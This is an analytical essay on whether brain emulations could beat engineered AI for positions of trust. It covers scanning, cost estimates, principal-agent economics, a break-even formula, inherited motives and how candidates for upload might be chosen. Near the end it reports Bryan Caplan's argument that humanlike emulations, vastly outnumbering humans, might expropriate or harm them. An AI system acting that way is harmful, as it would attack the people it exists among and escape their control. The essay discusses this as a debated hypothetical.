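# Trust, predictability and legal privilege as advantages of emulated minds over engineered AI

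## Emulated minds and engineered AI

A brain emulation is software that models a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. It is also called a whole brain emulation, a mind upload or, by the economist Robin Hanson, an "em". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The idea comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence because an emulation would be a computer program with a particular person's memories, skills and scruples. People design or train engineered AI from scratch, without copying any particular person.

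Engineered AI will probably do the same mental work as emulated minds for far less money, and would then take most of the jobs an emulation could fill, though perhaps not all of them. People might still want managers, overseers, judges or legislators whose minds resemble their own and go wrong in ways they recognise, and the law might give emulations rights or offices that it withholds from other software. It is unclear how good those reasons are and how long they would hold against a much cheaper competitor. There is no human emulation to study, so most of the evidence is argument, analogy and what researchers know about present humans and AI systems.

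### What an emulation is

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), Damon Binder divides brain emulation into two technical problems. Scanning captures how a particular brain is wired, and functionalization finds the rules by which neurons compute and change.

In the usual proposal for a scan, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into very thin sections and image each one. Software then traces each neuron through the images to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. At roughly 100 bits per synapse, recording the wiring would take about two petabytes (two million gigabytes). The procedure destroys the brain, so the original (the human whose brain is scanned) does not survive.

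Images of dead tissue don't show how the tissue worked, so researchers record and stimulate living neurons and adjust their equations until the digital neurons respond as the real ones did. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and the physics of that response has been understood for decades. Learning is much harder to understand. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and the brain grows and removes them over days and weeks. No current method can track individual synapses across an intact brain for that long, because imaging at the necessary resolution destroys the tissue. Binder thinks a model with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a new memory.

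The finished model runs on ordinary computer hardware, with a real or simulated body to supply its senses and carry out its movements.

A language model can already imitate a person's way of talking, but this is not the same as emulating their mind. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target by any means, while an emulation gives them by running the same causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent something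 plausible, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or report that it had no memory of it.

This matters a good deal for trust because an overseer or a judge meets cases that nobody described in advance, and a likeness built only from a person's outputs is most likely to act differently from that person in those cases.

Fidelity is the degree to which an emulation matches its original. Zanichelli and colleagues separate it from whether a model counts as an emulation at all, because a model can have the right kind of internal mechanisms and still predict its subject badly. They rate outward likeness by how complex the behaviour is, how much of the personality comes through, whether the likeness holds in unfamiliar situations, and whether the model keeps learning for seconds, days or years. For an office held for a decade, learning over years matters as much as likeness at the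 start. An emulation that began as a perfect match but learned differently from its original would gradually become a different person, and Binder doubts that the first emulations would avoid this.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes an em as having the mental habits and styles of the human behind it. If fidelity is high, it would have that person's expertise and loyalties, along with any vanity or bad temper. Hanson assumes that brains will remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks, so an employer could not keep the person's judgement and remove the vanity. Because an em is software, an operator could also run it faster or slower, store it, or copy it. Each copy would start with identical memories and diverge from there.

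Engineered AI is not a copy of any particular brain. A large language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, so much of it is human, but its developers choose its architecture and what its training rewards. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares such models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying the feathers and muscles of birds. Two borderline cases also count as engineered: AI that borrows general principles from neuroscience without copying any one brain, and the diary model, however convincing its imitation.

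### Where emulation stands

The record so far concerns small animals, and it is a record of parts. The table draws on Zanichelli and colleagues, Schons and Binder.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Best running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete | basic locomotion in a simulated body, no learning |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for adult brains of both sexes | feeding and grooming circuits |
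| Mouse | about 70 million | a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with proofreading under way | single regions, such as a column of 50,000 neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | about a cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly without proofreading | all neurons, with estimated wiring, at 1/120th of real speed |

Emulation has fallen short even for the worm, whose wiring has been public since 1986. The most advanced simulation of the whole animal that Binder could cite in 2026, BAAIWorm, can crawl, but its synapses are fixed, it cannot learn and it does not correspond to any individual worm. This is partly because recordings of the worm's neurons are scarce. According to Schons, the best experiments capture about half of the neurons when the worm is held still and fewer than a third when it can move, because no algorithm can keep up with its wriggling.

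Work on emulating the fruit fly has gone better. In 2024 a group at Berkeley fed simulated sugar signals to the taste neurons of a model with the fly's full wiring diagram, and the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But the group had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model did not fly or learn.

The human entry in the table was a test of computing capacity and did not reproduce anyone's personality. Researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors for about five minutes of biological time, or about ten hours of computing at that speed. They estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a fraction of its real number of synapses.

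Schons, who led the 2025 report, estimates that the first human emulation model will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He calls this date optimistic, says it depends on first emulating an animal with under a million neurons, and allows an error of 20 to 50 years. Researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains to get enough of it, so Schons expects the first models to be generic. A generic model would not be a copy of a known person whose past conduct others could check before giving it power. His estimate therefore does not apply to emulations that could take over the reputation of a particular person, such as a respected judge, and he gives no date for those.

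### What an emulation would cost

Binder's central estimate is that running one emulation would take about 20,000 H100-equivalents and cost $40,000 an hour. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing.) The memo was posted on the forum LessWrong on 28 April 2026 under the handle djbinder, according to LessWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation* index. It came from Defenses in Depth, the blog that the biosecurity team at the funder Coefficient Giving announced in *Introducing Defenses in Depth*. The profile *Damon Binder*, on the site of the research programme MATS, lists Binder as a member of that team, so it is safe to infer that Binder wrote the memo.

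The calculation uses a reference model from the 2025 report, in which each neuron has five electrical compartments and the computer updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second. Simulating a human brain at normal speed this way takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per second, 98 per cent of them for synapses. An H100 chip can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ per second on this kind of work, because the circuits that make it fast at running AI models don't help with a brain's irregular wiring. The arithmetic alone would therefore need about 209,000 chips. Moving data in and out of memory would raise the total to between 400,000 and a million.

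Binder then economises. Cortical neurons fire only one to five times a second, so nearly all of those synapse updates compute nothing. A program that touches a synapse only when a signal arrives, and that uses lower-precision arithmetic, brings the processing down to roughly 5,000 chips' worth, even with the machinery for learning added in. At that point memory becomes the limit, because the state of every synapse must sit in fast memory whether or not anything is happening there. It fills about 3.5 petabytes. If engineers can discard the weakest synapses without harm, it shrinks to about 2 petabytes, and with 80 gigabytes on each chip

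2 × 10¹⁵ bytes ÷ 8 × 10¹⁰ bytes per chip = 25,000 chips,

which Binder carries forward, in round figures, as 20,000. At $2 per chip per hour the bill is $40,000. The full range runs from 10,000 to 40,000 chips, or $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

An emulation thinking at human speed would cost $40,000 an hour, 200 times as much as a senior knowledge worker at about $200 an hour. Binder estimates that the same chips could run it up to about five times faster. At that speed, an hour's worth of work would cost $8,000, or 40 times the worker's rate. The memo therefore gives a range of 40 to 200 times.

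These figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. They assume that five-compartment neurons are detailed enough, which no one knows, and that discarding synapses does no damage, which no one has tested in a simulation of this kind. No published benchmark covers signal traffic among tens of thousands of chips. The prices are current cloud rates and exclude the cost of the scan. Binder also discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed arithmetic, and describes them as less polished than the main text.

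The error could also run the other way. Engineers might train a smaller network to imitate the emulation, which is called distillation. Binder could not work out how much that would save, but it might be a lot. However, a network trained to match an emulation's outputs is more like the diary model, so it loses some of the advantages that make an emulation worth wanting.

Cheaper chips would narrow the gap between the cost of an emulation and human wages, but would do much less to narrow the gap with engineered AI, which runs on the same chips. Whether anyone would hire an emulation depends on this second gap, the extra cost of using one instead of an engineered AI for the same work. Binder estimates that the chips for a single emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 simultaneous copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 copies if future models need a hundred chips each. Writing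 a 2,000-word memo would cost a few cents with an AI model and around a million times as much with an emulation. Binder concedes that the comparisons are uneven, but even the one most favorable to emulations puts their cost at a hundred or more times that of engineered AI.

Emulations would also be scarce. Under the chip supply projections Binder uses, one per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2026 would run about twenty of them. If they had work at all, it would have to be in a few posts where it mattered a great deal who held them.

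### Which technology comes first

Hanson's book, published in 2016 and revised in 2018, is the fullest attempt to describe a society of emulations, and its economics depends on emulations arriving well before other AI reaches human level. Hanson assumed that emulations, or ems, would be cheap to make, and judged from the pace of progress at the time that other AI would be "less than halfway to human level abilities" when they arrived. Ems would then have no comparable AI competitors for a long time. An employer could train one em, copy it a million times and have a workforce that nothing else could match. An em would not need to be especially trusted to find work, because no other artificial mind could do the job.

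Progress in AI has made that assumption outdated. Engineered systems already do a wide range of skilled mental work, while nobody has emulated even a worm that learns. AI could speed up emulation research, but probably not enough for emulation to catch up. Schons expects large gains at some steps, but the slow steps involve handling biological tissue, and chemistry limits how fast they can go. Binder estimates how long a human emulation would take if AI as capable as humans in every area arrived tomorrow. Neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments, so finding the rules of learning would take three months to a year. A trial on a mouse would add two to four months, and the human scan another two to four. Binder's most optimistic total is about six months, which assumes that computer simulations replace most of the experiments and everything works the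 first time, but more than a year is more likely.

The first emulated person, if there ever is one, will enter a labour market that already has capable, much cheaper AI. Hanson asked what happens when emulations can do nearly every job, but the more relevant question now is what an emulation could offer that an engineered AI could not.

Binder names four properties that might set emulations apart:

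1. An emulation is a specific person, whose identity and expertise carry over.
2. It has human values by construction, without anyone having to specify them or train them in.
3. Its cognition is known and bounded, since people have long experience of what human minds can and cannot do.
4. People may trust it for social or political reasons, whatever its technical merits.

Binder gives little weight to the last two, arguing that predictable minds are easier to engineer than to inherit and that emulations would add little legitimacy while biological humans with AI tools are available. The memo's overall assessment of emulations is negative, but it covers only whether they could reduce risk during the transition to advanced AI, not their possible role in the longer run. Later sections examine all four properties over that longer run, along with legal privilege, a possible advantage missing from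 Binder's list. A legislature could grant emulations rights, or reserve an office for them, even if their minds were no more trustworthy than the alternatives.

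## What a position of trust requires and what it is worth

An emulation that costs a hundred or more times as much as engineered AI is worth hiring only where the price of the work is small compared with the damage a bad worker could do. Such jobs are positions of trust, in which the holder has power that other people cannot fully check and that could hurt them badly. Examples include a company treasurer who can move money without a second signature and a judge whose rulings hardly anyone will read.

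### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to depend on an agent one cannot fully check. Trustworthiness is how reliably the agent does what others gave it power to do, whatever they believe about it. *Trust*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. On its account, people who trust someone accept being vulnerable to them and rely on them to be both competent and willing. Monitoring reduces that vulnerability, and past a certain point, people who monitor someone more closely are trusting them less.

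Bernard Madoff had people's trust without deserving it. His New York investment firm was a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, notes that supposedly canny professionals entrusted billions to it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined the firm and missed the fraud. The SEC's Office of Inspector General, in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), found that the agency had received detailed complaints and could have exposed the scheme with proper follow-up at any time between June 1992 and December 2008. It found no evidence that improper connections had influenced the examiners. One examination team was made up entirely of lawyers with little experience of options trading, according to TIME's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures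 on Madoff*.

The Madoff affair also involved misplaced mistrust. The analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly sent the SEC detailed, correct warnings about Madoff, but the agency did not rely on them. O'Neill's example of misplaced mistrust is the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, which some British and German parents refused because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than the disease. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI, where people may rely on untrustworthy systems or refuse to rely on sound ones whose behaviour or intentions they find opaque.

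An emulation could therefore win a post by being more trustworthy than engineered AI, or just by being more trusted. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. O'Neill cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90 per cent of British respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 per cent trusted journalists. Such polls measure attitudes to a type of person, but a patient needs to judge whether a particular doctor is honest and competent. A general preference for "humanlike minds" is also an attitude to a type, so it is no evidence that a particular emulation won't steal. Evidence about individuals is harder to get because, as O'Neill observes, untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness.

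Philosophers disagree about whether trustworthiness depends on motive. Some would call an agent trustworthy if it is likely enough to do the job, for whatever reason. Annette Baier held that trust relies on goodwill, which is why we can be betrayed by a friend but only disappointed by a broken alarm clock. A job-holder's worth depends on how likely they are to do the job rather than on the motive itself, though motive may be good evidence of how they will act in a situation nobody planned for.

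### The principal-agent problem

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that includes making some decisions for the principal. In economists' standard account, depending on an agent is costly because the agent usually knows more than the principal and may want something different.

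*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) distinguishes two ways a principal can be ignorant about an agent. Adverse selection involves hidden information, as when a firm hiring a treasurer cannot tell which candidates are honest. Moral hazard involves hidden action, as when the firm cannot see everything the treasurer does after starting work.

Principals spend money vetting candidates, then monitoring the agent they choose and setting budgets and rules. The agent may also pay for guarantees, such as a bond that compensates the principal for certain harms. Jensen and Meckling call this bonding. Some of the agent's decisions will still differ from those the principal would have wanted, and the resulting cost is the residual loss. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of monitoring, bonding and residual loss. They developed the theory for company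 managers but thought the problem existed in every organisation, including universities, unions and government.

Having human values would not exempt an emulation from all this, since humans have them too and some still defraud their employers. Even sharing the principal's values would not be enough, as *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains. In the economists' idealised model, conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. If the principal knew everything the agent knew, she could write a contract that made even a selfish agent serve her. But an agent with exactly her goals can still act against her wishes when their information differs. For example, an emulated manager who wants exactly what the owners want might sell a division they would have kept, because it has seen figures they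 haven't.

A better argument for emulations is that rewards could motivate them. Owners usually align a manager's interests with their own by rewarding good results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this doesn't work on an AI agent, which leaves only monitoring and built-in constraints. A faithful emulation would presumably want money, a good reputation or to keep running, and an employer could offer these as it would to anyone else. The value of this advantage depends on how faithful the emulation is and whether the law lets it keep what it earns.

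Constraints on an agent also have drawbacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that giving AI agents wider powers to act leaves the principal with less to review but increases the number of actions that can go wrong. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that agency costs typically rise as the agent gets more discretion and as tasks become more complex, especially if the principal could not do them personally. Most positions of trust have all of these features.

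### Four kinds of role

The roles that people most often suggest keeping for humanlike minds are management, oversight of AI systems, adjudication and political office. The comparison below is based on an analogy with how humans hold these roles now.

| Role | Who must trust the holder | What others can check afterwards | Worst loss | Does consent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | owners and lenders, and to some extent staff | accounts and results, though luck is hard to separate from judgement | usually the value of the firm, plus harm to outsiders | little, beyond that of the owners |
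| Oversight of AI systems | the developer or operator, regulators and the public | logged approvals, but a missed danger may leave no trace | no clear upper limit | somewhat, since outsiders bear much of the risk |
| Adjudication | both parties and the public | reasons and procedure, less often the facts | liberty or a fortune in one case, faith in the courts over many | yes, because losers must accept the ruling |
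| Political office | all citizens, including opponents | votes and public acts, though their effects stay in dispute | war, or a holder whom nobody can remove | yes, as the source of the holder's authority |

The value of trust is easiest to estimate for managers, because most of the harm from a breach is lost money. The harm also grows with the power of the person trusted. In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026), the median loss from frauds by owners and executives was more than nine times that from frauds by employees. Executives have access to more money, so the difference need not mean that they are less honest.

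An overseer of AI systems decides whether a system may go into use, take a risky action or keep running. The role requires competence as well as willingness. For a while, an overseer who misses a well-hidden danger has the same record as one who had no danger to find. The SEC's examiners had no corrupt tie to Madoff that affected their work, but they missed his fraud because they did not know what to look for. A conscientious emulation with an ordinary person's understanding of AI could fail in the same way.

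A judge is not the agent of either party, and payment for a favourable verdict is a bribe. Bonuses, the remedy that works best on managers, therefore cannot be used on judges, and the public depends more on choosing people of good character and on letting higher courts review their reasons. Emulations that serve as judges lose one advantage over engineered AI, that an employer can motivate them with bonuses. If they keep an advantage, it lies in the character of the person copied.

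A lack of consent is hard to include in an expected loss. If losing parties defy a judge whose kind of mind they reject, the expected loss can include the effort of enforcing the rulings. But citizens who never agreed to a legislator's authority have a complaint even if the laws are good, and a principal cannot settle it by comparing error rates. Competence can still be a basis for choosing between candidates whom the citizens would accept.

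### The break-even condition

People were paying extra for trust long before anyone thought of emulations. Adam Smith, in *Of the Causes of Improvement in the productive Powers of Labour* (1776), the first book of *The Wealth of Nations*, observed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than many workers of equal or greater skill "on account of the precious materials with which they are intrusted". The same reasoning gives a condition for hiring an emulation. For each candidate, add up a year's running cost, the cost of checking its work, and the expected loss, which is the chance of a serious failure multiplied by the size of the loss. The emulation is worth hiring if its total is lower:

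Rₑ + Cₑ + pₑL < Rₐ + Cₐ + pₐL

R is the running cost, C the checking cost, p the yearly chance of serious failure and L the loss if it happens. The subscript e marks the emulation and a the engineered AI. Rearranging gives the reduction in risk that the emulation must deliver:

pₐ − pₑ > [(Rₑ − Rₐ) + (Cₑ − Cₐ)] ÷ L

The figures that follow are illustrative. At Binder's central estimate of $40,000 an hour, a working year of 2,000 hours costs $80 million. Suppose the alternative costs $400,000, both need the same amount of checking, and a serious failure would lose the whole $10 billion at stake. Then

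($80,000,000 − $400,000) ÷ $10,000,000,000 = 0.00796,

and the emulation must cut the yearly chance of total loss by about 0.8 percentage points, for instance from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

If prices fall so that the emulation costs $400,000 a year and the AI $4,000, the emulation still costs a hundred times as much, but the cost premium is only $396,000. The same 0.8 points justify that premium with about $50 million at stake. What matters here is the premium in dollars, which a mid-sized company might pay even if the ratio stays enormous.

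| Illustrative case | Emulation, per year | Alternative, per year | At stake | Required cut in yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, at human speed | $80 million | $400,000 | $10 billion | 0.8 points |
| The same work, done five times faster | $16 million | $400,000 | $10 billion | 0.16 points |
| 50 hours a year, at human speed | $2 million | $10,000 | $10 billion | 0.02 points |
| Full-time, after prices fall | $400,000 | $4,000 | $50 million | 0.8 points |

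An emulation cannot remove more risk than the AI poses. If the AI's yearly chance of losing the $10 billion were 0.5 per cent, a flawless emulation would save $50 million a year on average but cost almost $80 million more than the AI. The case for emulations therefore weakens as engineered AI becomes more reliable.

The principal could also spend the difference on checking the AI. At $400,000 each, $79.6 million would hire 199 human professionals to check it full time. An emulation has to be safer than the AI under all that supervision, which is a much higher standard than being safer than the AI alone. The standard should not be set too high, though, because extra checkers help only if they can recognise a failure. In the Madoff case, more examiners of the same kind would probably have missed the fraud too.

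A harder problem is that nobody could observe a difference of 0.8 percentage points in an ordinary career. An office-holder with a 0.8 per cent chance of disaster each year would still have a 5 per cent chance of going 373 years without one. Principals will therefore have to rely on what they believe about the risks from indirect evidence. A principal can use the inequality to judge whether hiring an emulation is wise only by putting in the true chances, whereas predicting whether anyone will hire one requires the chances that principals believe. Emulations could hold posts they do not merit if people overestimate how safe humanlike minds are, or lose posts they do merit if people underestimate it.

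Expected loss is also a crude measure of what a principal would pay. A firm that one disaster would ruin might pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance. But people often choose not to insure. Smith estimated that at least nineteen houses in twenty had no fire insurance, and he attributed this mostly to thoughtless disregard for the risk.

Principals also tend to ignore losses that fall on others. A firm worth $2 billion can bear at most $2 billion of a $10 billion loss, and if it counts only that share, it will want a reduction of about 4 percentage points before it pays for the emulation. This matters most for the oversight of AI systems, where much of the worst loss would fall on people who had no part in the hiring. A private developer could reasonably refuse, from its own point of view, an overseer that would benefit the public.

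### Which seats could bear the cost

Chief executives' pay at large companies shows that small differences between people can be worth a great deal when enough depends on them. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier built a model in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008) in which the most talented chief executives run the largest firms, and fitted it to American data. In the fitted model, replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise the firm's value by only 0.016 per cent, yet the best earns over 500 per cent more. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat later checked the idea against years outside the original data in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*. Between 2007 and 2009, average firm value fell by 17 per cent and pay fell by 28 per cent. Over the next two years, firm value rose by 19 per cent and pay rose by 22 per cent.

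The result is about talent, so it applies to trust only by analogy. Other economists explain high pay as "skimming", in which executives take advantage of weak boards to overpay themselves. If they are right, high pay is poor evidence that owners get their money's worth. Even if the model is right, its figures are discouraging for emulations, because an advantage of 0.016 per cent would cover an $80 million bill only at a firm worth about $500 billion.

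The number of hours a position requires matters as much as the stakes. An operator can store an emulation between tasks, so a position that needs 50 hours of judgement a year would cost $2 million. With $10 billion at stake, the emulation would need to be only 0.02 percentage points safer to justify its cost. Such a position might involve making the final decision on whether to release a powerful AI system, or hearing the last appeal in a very large commercial dispute. The emulation would also need hours of preparation to learn enough about the matter to judge it well.

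Ordinary employment fails the test however trustworthy the emulation is. Even after the fall in prices, an emulated claims clerk costs $396,000 a year more than an engineered one. If a clerk's worst mistake would cost $100,000, an employer who chose the emulation would lose money even if the engineered clerk made that mistake every year and the emulated clerk never did. Employers could justify a workforce of emulations only if the premium fell below the harm that each worker could do.

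### The human candidate

Biological humans can already hold all of these posts. A senior professional at $200 an hour costs $400,000 for a 2,000-hour year, the same as the alternative in the $10 billion example. An emulation costing $80 million would therefore also have to be about 0.8 percentage points safer than a good human.

It is hard to see why an emulation would be more trustworthy than a living person. On the day of the scan, a perfectly faithful emulation is as trustworthy as its original was, and any flaw in the copying probably makes it less so. Any advantage over living people would have to come from being software, perhaps because others can test it more thoroughly, or from the choice of original. The original is dead by then, so the emulation should be compared with the best living person willing to take the post. An emulation of an exceptional judge might be better than that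 person, and could stay on the bench long after the judge would have retired.

Speed gives emulations only a small advantage. An emulation running five times faster than a person could review five times as many decisions, but that helps little when the AI systems being reviewed run in thousands of copies. A human overseer with AI tools could also review more decisions, at far lower cost.

If emulations ever cost $400,000 a year, the same as the human professional, the choice between them would depend on checking costs and the chance of failure and, in courts and legislatures, on whom people were willing to obey. A slight advantage in testing or a slight doubt about an emulation's fidelity could decide whether it got the job.

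## Humanlike motivation

What the holder of a position of trust wants matters most when nobody is checking. Several writers think this favours emulations, because an emulation gets its motives from a particular person, and people have long experience of what other people want. This is the inheritance argument, and it needs four premises:

1. A faithful emulation keeps its original's motives.
2. Those motives fall within a range that other people can live with.
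3. The motives survive life as software.
4. Engineered AI offers no equal assurance about its own motives.

If all four hold, a principal who cannot check an agent's work has more reason to rely on an emulation than on an engineered AI. The argument is about trustworthiness, so it could be sound even if the public disliked emulations.

Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, called emulations "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs" and said that they have our values. Showing a picture of marching soldiers, Salamon added that sharing our values had its downsides. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, gave three reasons for thinking emulation a safer route to advanced AI: emulations would inherit human values, people could understand them, and the equipment needed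 to build them would give plenty of warning. Bostrom had doubts about the first reason. Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 27*, includes the objection that humans are often not very nice, which makes human nature a questionable template.

Daniel Eth (2017) is more hopeful in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, because a human brain already has safeguards, such as compassion, that a designer would otherwise have to build. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) call inherited motives a "double-edged sword" in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, since aggression and the pursuit of power could be inherited too.

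There is some evidence from neuroscience about whether a copy would keep its original's motives, and plenty from human conduct about what those motives are like. But there is little except analogy to indicate whether the motives would last once the copy was running as software.

### Errors in how an emulation learns

Whatever made the original person honest is presumably in the brain's wiring, so a good enough scan would capture it. But that honesty could change once the emulation starts running, because experience keeps changing a brain's connections over hours and days. Neuroscientists call these lasting changes plasticity.

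The rules of plasticity are the hardest part of a brain to model, partly because they depend on so much chemistry. Chains of enzymes, gene activation and the production of new proteins all affect whether a synapse strengthens and for how long. Current models mostly leave this chemistry out. Researchers fit their equations to how synapses respond to particular kinds of stimulation in the laboratory, and nobody knows whether the same equations hold during everyday brain activity.

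The practical way to learn more is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and break them open at set times to read their chemical state. Binder estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million measurements $5 billion to $10 billion, but does not know how many would be enough. Neurons in a dish may also behave differently from neurons in a head. Mineault and colleagues think plasticity and learning rules are perhaps the most important thing a wiring diagram leaves out. With present technology, researchers would have to work out such properties separately for each of thousands of types of brain cell.

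This would matter less if small errors did little harm. Eth expects that minor mistakes in an emulation may be tolerable, because the brain is resilient to small disturbances. This view has some support, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak.

But people are much less resilient to small chemical changes that act all over the brain. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and tranquillisers such as diazepam make it harder to form memories. A difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects a person's style of thinking. An error in a plasticity rule would act more like a drug than an injury, because the program would apply the same wrong rule to every synapse of that type, and the effects would not cancel out as random errors in separate synapses might.

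Binder draws the same comparison, and expects an emulation with slightly wrong rules to resemble a person after long exposure to a drug. It would be coherent and recognisable, but its learning, emotional control and personality would have changed. For a position of trust, this is worse than an obvious failure, because people might well appoint an emulation that remembered all the original's cases and told the same jokes, but felt a little less dread at the thought of convicting an innocent person. The emulation might not notice the difference either, since it would have to judge its present feelings against memories recalled by the same altered brain.

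Developers may have little reason to correct errors in an emulation's values. *Superintelligence 27* includes Bostrom's point that an emulation might need higher fidelity to inherit human values than to be a useful worker. A company can find out in a week whether an emulated accountant balances the books, but it might take years to find out whether the accountant is as scrupulous as the original. A customer who cannot see the difference will not pay for it.

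Eth draws the relation between safety and likeness to the brain as a J-shaped curve. As AI borrows more of the brain's design, it gets messier and its developers find it harder to give it the values they want, so safety falls. As the system nears a full copy of a brain, it starts to inherit human values and safety rises steeply. The curve is based on Eth's judgement and not on data. If it is roughly right, a poor emulation could be more dangerous than an engineered AI, since it would have neither the values its developers wanted nor those of the person it was copied from.

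Restarting the emulation often could limit the damage. Salamon notes that an operator could save a copy at a good moment and return to it whenever the running version began to feel different. A spur, which is a copy made for one short task and then ended, could drift only for as long as the task lasted. This would suit an overseer who makes a single decision about whether to release an AI system, but not a manager, who has to remember past mistakes. Salamon also joked that Big Brother could use restarts to keep a person's goals fixed, and an employer could certainly use them to reverse an emulation's change of mind.

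### Choosing the original

A perfect copy of a cruel person would be cruel. Human motives also include ambition and loyalty to one's own group. Mineault and colleagues list warfare and favouritism towards family, party, gender and race among the reasons to hesitate before using the brain as a model for safe AI. People can live with one another's motives partly because they have police, elections and locks, and because few people hold much power. The inheritance argument needs the stronger claim that a particular person's motives would be safe in a particular post. Power also corrupts people, which is a separate problem.

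The obvious way to get an emulated mind with good motives is to copy an unusually good person. Eth thinks this would tend to happen because more people would want to upload someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical, especially while the technology was new and the public was debating whom to upload. But Eth concedes that unethical people might have the means to get themselves uploaded, and that commercial demand could favour profitable workers over ethical ones.

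In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose a procedure for choosing whom to upload, based on how astronauts, judges and medical trial volunteers are selected. They would accept only volunteers aged 21 to 65 and would advertise worldwide. Applicants would give their medical history and write a short essay on why they wanted to be uploaded. Those who passed would take a long series of tests of personality, values and intelligence, made slightly tedious on purpose to deter the half-hearted. The finalists would then live with one another and with the researchers for as long as the project could afford.

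The procedure rules out anyone with a significant brain injury, dementia, a conviction for a violent crime or one of several psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial and narcissistic personality disorder. It also excludes researchers on the project and their families. Among those left, Feygin and colleagues want people who are friendly, charitable and averse to conflict. Using a standard list of ten human values from social psychology, they look for people who care about achievement, stimulation and independence, about those close to them, and about the welfare of everyone. They would prefer people who are less motivated by power and tradition.

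Some of these criteria have little to do with trust. Feygin and colleagues favour achievement, stimulation and independence because studies link them to satisfaction with life, but people can be satisfied with their lives and still be dishonest. Aversion to conflict might suit the first emulation people meet, but it is a bad trait in an auditor or a judge, who has to tell powerful people things they don't want to hear. Feygin and colleagues acknowledge that the choice should depend on the job.

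The residential stage is probably the most informative, because researchers would see how candidates treat other people from day to day. But candidates would know that the researchers were watching, and being uploaded would give them a form of immortality, so someone who wanted power would have a strong reason to be charming until the scan was over. A long career in which the candidate could have taken bribes but did not would be better evidence because it is much harder to fake, especially if it began before anybody could hope to be uploaded.

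Feygin and colleagues plan for the donor's lifelong support, which assumes that the donor survives the scan. If scanning destroys the brain, the only candidates will be people who are willing to die for the project or are already dying. Nobody knows whether that group would be unusually public-spirited or unusually eager for a second life.

They also recommend uploading several people from different cultures, chiefly so that more of the public would find an emulation they could relate to and the donors would know others in the same situation. Uploading several people would also help guard against a bad choice. Even an excellent choice guarantees less than it seems to. Mineault and colleagues, who use Gandhi as their example of an exemplary mind, point out that identical twins can lead very different lives. A copy of Gandhi would share his memories and so have more in common with him than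 a twin would, but it would still go on to have different experiences.

### Caplan's conflict argument

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks humanlike motives would make emulations more dangerous. In a June 2016 Econlib post, part of an argument with his colleague Hanson, he argues that biological humans would stay in charge of politics and business as long as artificial minds were psychologically like robots. If emulations were psychologically like humans, he thinks they would probably do terrible things to the first generation of biological humans to meet them.

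Caplan's reasons come from Hanson's own scenario, in which emulations vastly outnumber biological humans and do all the work, while the humans own most of the wealth. Emulations run so fast that they live through years in a day. Within a few emulation generations, they would have their own identity and social networks, with few ties to the slow, rich humans. Among humans, such divisions have led to expropriation and genocide.

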